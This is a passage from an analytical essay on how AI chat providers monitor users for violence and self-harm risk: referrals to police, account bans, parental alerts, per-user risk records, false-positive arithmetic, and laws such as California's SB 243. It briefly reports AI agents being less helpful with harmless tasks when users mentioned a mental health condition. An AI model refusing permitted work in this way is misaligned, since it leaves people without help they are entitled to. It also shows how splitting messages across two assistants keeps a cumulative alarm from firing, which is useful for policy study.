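Replying more carefully is the easiest response to justify, because an innocent user would lose little. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT will share less information that could be misused when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). For Nora, this could mean no help with the photograph in May. The evidence that this approach works comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests, such as those of its safety summaries.

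Crisis resources are also easy to provide, but an assistant has to offer them at the right moment. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, used more than 4,000 prompts to test ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. The test measured whether a referral appeared, which is easier to establish than whether a teenager then called anyone. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT gave Adam Raine more than 100 referrals.

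OpenAI is also introducing forced breaks. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. This rule is cumulative because the pause depends on a count across conversations. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI made people slightly less lonely, but their participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to stop and were not in crisis. A person who is planning an attack may open another assistant instead.

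OpenAI responds in more carefully graded steps to users who try to find child sexual abuse material. ChatGPT interrupts with a warning, and OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The same arrangement would suit other risks, because a person who loses access to an assistant may still need someone to talk to.

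Human review comes before the more drastic steps. OpenAI's trained reviewers read the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user, or refer the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured risk criteria. Review should reduce false alarms, but OpenAI has not published an error rate for its reviewers. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that management overruled the reviewers.

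Parents can get an alert when ChatGPT's software and reviewers detect possible acute distress in a linked teenager's chats, though they can't read the conversations. In trials by the Youth AI Safety Institute, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive history. The institute concludes that alerts depend on accumulated history and not on how serious a message is.

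If that is right, ChatGPT's parental alerts would miss a child who mentions suicide for the first time, because they rely on a running total with no separate trigger for emergencies. A test of single messages has the opposite fault, since it can miss risk that builds up gradually. The sample is small, though. Thirteen new accounts with no alerts are compatible with an alert rate of up to about 20% for such accounts, and OpenAI has not published the rule it uses.

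Closing an account stops the assistant from helping with a plan, at least until the user opens another one, but it also ends the record of that user's conversations. After June 2025, OpenAI could learn nothing more from Van Rootselaar's first account, and the second account started from zero, whatever risk the first had shown. When a company bans someone as a danger to others without telling anybody, the danger may remain, but the company can no longer observe it through that account.

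OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It has over a billion weekly users, so that is about one referral for every five million users. The company gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous, how many were joking, or what the police did. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027.

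*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) draws on police records and news reports to describe two referrals by Anthropic that show how hard these judgements are. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company called the police the following Tuesday morning. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September nobody had charged him. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her after Anthropic reported her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

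Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold, no time limit and no account of what happens to conversations that reviewers decide not to report. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether four days was a failure or normal practice. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent.

### Should a company keep a risk record on each user?

A slow rise in risk can't be seen without the earlier measurements. If no record is kept, Nora's question about the gym will be treated as a stranger's every time. Companies already keep some history for this purpose. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, past and repeat violations affect what action the company takes, and it can't recognise a banned user who returns unless it keeps something about them.

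A risk record documents a person's worst moments, and the company may not be able to keep it private. OpenAI tried to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The case is exceptional because the user is dead and the public interest is strong. But if other judges agree, a suicidal person's chats, and any risk score the company derives from them, may have less legal protection than the person's email.

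People who know about the record may also stop confiding. In the earlier example, a detector flags 1,350 of 1,500 at-risk users. If a third of the 1,500 stop writing about their thoughts, the detector can find only 900, and the 500 who stop also lose whatever relief they got from writing. Nobody has measured how large this effect is for AI assistants, but it probably depends on what happens after a user is flagged. A user may accept a gentler reply but say nothing at all once they hear that a diary entry led to an arrest.

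Wrongful flags are inevitable when the danger is rare, and some groups will suffer more of them. This follows from arithmetic even if the detector works equally well for everyone. If *p* is the share of a group at risk, *s* the sensitivity and PPV the positive predictive value, the false-positive rate is

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · s.

Suppose that 0.3% of users in one group and 0.1% in another are at risk, and that in both groups the detector catches 90% of at-risk users and 12% of its alarms are correct. The false-positive rate is then 2.0% in the first group and 0.7% in the second, so a harmless member of the first group is three times as likely to be flagged. The developer can equalise these rates only by making the detector less sensitive for one group or its alarms less reliable for the other.

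The detector won't work equally well for everyone. Someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder may describe violent thoughts that horrify them, and a survivor of abuse may write about violence for months. Yildirim's agents were already less helpful with harmless tasks when users mentioned a mental health condition. To find such differences, a company would have to compare error rates between groups, which requires knowing who belongs to each. It could ask volunteers for this information, which is better than guessing it from users' chats.

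A mistaken ban can do the most damage to someone who relies on the assistant. That person loses a source of support, and perhaps months of saved context, just when the company believes they are in danger. A ban is therefore hard to justify when only the user is at risk. The argument for one is much stronger when the assistant is helping to endanger somebody else.

These objections are strongest against a single permanent score that applies to everything a user does. A narrower record seems defensible if it covers one harm, includes the evidence for it and allows only certain responses. A note about Nora's fixation on her former partner could make ChatGPT more careful with photographs and addresses without affecting how it helps with her tax return.

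### Three ways to limit the record

The simplest limit is an expiry date, which OpenAI already uses for its safety summaries. An expiry date limits what a court or an intruder can obtain, and gives people a chance to move on from a bad month. But it also erases evidence of dangers that develop slowly. A note from June 2025 that lasted 90 days would have disappeared by the end of September, more than four months before the attack. How long a record is kept should therefore depend on the harm, and a company needs to keep the record of a ban for longer than the conversations that led to it.

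The user's own phone or computer could instead calculate the score and send the company only an alarm, so the history of scores would stay with the user. For today's main assistants the gain in privacy is modest, since the chats already pass through the company's servers. A user could also clear the history by resetting or replacing the device. With permission, though, on-device scoring could cover several assistants at once, which a company's server can't do.

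Companies could also let users see the record and correct it. A novelist could explain that the murders in the record are fictional, and Nora could point out that a note confuses her former partner with her brother. OpenAI accepts appeals against bans and other enforcement actions, but only after it has acted. If a mistaken note only makes ChatGPT respond more cautiously, the user may never have an action to appeal.

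Giving users full access to the notes about them has a drawback when the danger is to somebody else, because a person planning an attack could learn which words to avoid. This matters less for self-harm, where openness could help because the user may want the support. A sensible compromise would be to show users their self-harm notes in full, but tell them only that a note about harm to others exists and have an independent reviewer check the details. The companies haven't publicly tested these designs against one another.

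### Histories that no provider sees whole

Even a well-designed record covers only one account, and a person can have several. Splitting a history between two assistants can prevent a cumulative alarm from going off. In the earlier example, weekly flags of 2, 3, 2, 4, 6, 9, 13 and 18 pushed the running sum past its limit of 10 in week 7. If the user divides these messages equally between two products, each records half the flags. With the same settings, the sum in each product is only 1.5 in week 7 and 5.5 in week 8, so neither raises an alarm.

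Providers could share warnings with each other. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which platforms exchange signals about child sexual exploitation. Extending this to suicide would mean telling other companies that a user may want to die, and a false alarm would spread to every product the person uses. The case for sharing is stronger when a user is banned for credible threats against others, though a wrongly banned user would need a way to correct the record with every company that received the warning.

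If the risk score depends on the assistant's memory, Nora can reset it by deleting a few entries, perhaps for reasons unrelated to her partner. If the company keeps a separate safety record, the score survives, but deleting the entries does less than she probably believes. The company should at least tell users whether it keeps such a record.

A shared account combines several people's messages into one record. If Nora's sister writes a crime novel on the same account, the record may look like that of a dangerous person when neither of them is dangerous. If the sister uses it for recipes, her messages may make Nora's risk look lower than it is. Separate profiles would help if people used them.

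An account can also have the wrong age. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically moves users to the teenage version if its software estimates that they are under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers registered as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version over many days of testing. In October, OpenAI announced a stronger age-prediction system that keeps checking for new signals.

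### What the law requires

US federal law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they find, but it imposes no general duty to report a user who may attack somebody. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want the courts to recognise such a duty. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a Californian precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

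Even if Stacey wins, the ruling might not cover risk that builds up slowly. Under a California statute, therapists can be liable for failing to protect others only when a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Nora's former partner is identifiable, but she has never threatened him. A court that applied the same rule would find no duty to warn him, however alarming her questions were when taken together.

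California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, which probably includes general assistants in at least some uses. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also send break reminders to users they know are minors at least every three hours during continuing interactions. People injured by a violation can sue.

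The definition includes a lasting relationship, but a single expression of suicidal thoughts or a few hours of continuous use triggers these duties. A teenager who writes for twenty minutes every night for a year may never see a reminder. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but this count doesn't distinguish between a hundred people who received one referral each and one person who received a hundred. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. An operator could choose to track them over time, but the law doesn't explicitly require this. It also doesn't require anyone to tell a parent or the police.

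Canadian ministers warned in February that they would change the law if OpenAI did not quickly improve its procedures (The Logic, 2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, argues that companies need enforceable duties, not just voluntary promises. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor, told Lethbridge News Now that any reporting law should require companies to tell the police about serious threats to safety but be narrow enough to protect users' privacy.

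The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Under the act's preamble, this can include harm that accumulates over time. A regulator could therefore use evidence from a user's whole relationship with an assistant to show that the assistant falls under the ban. But the ban covers manipulation and exploitation by the system, and it does not require a provider to track a user's risk or to act when that risk rises for other reasons.
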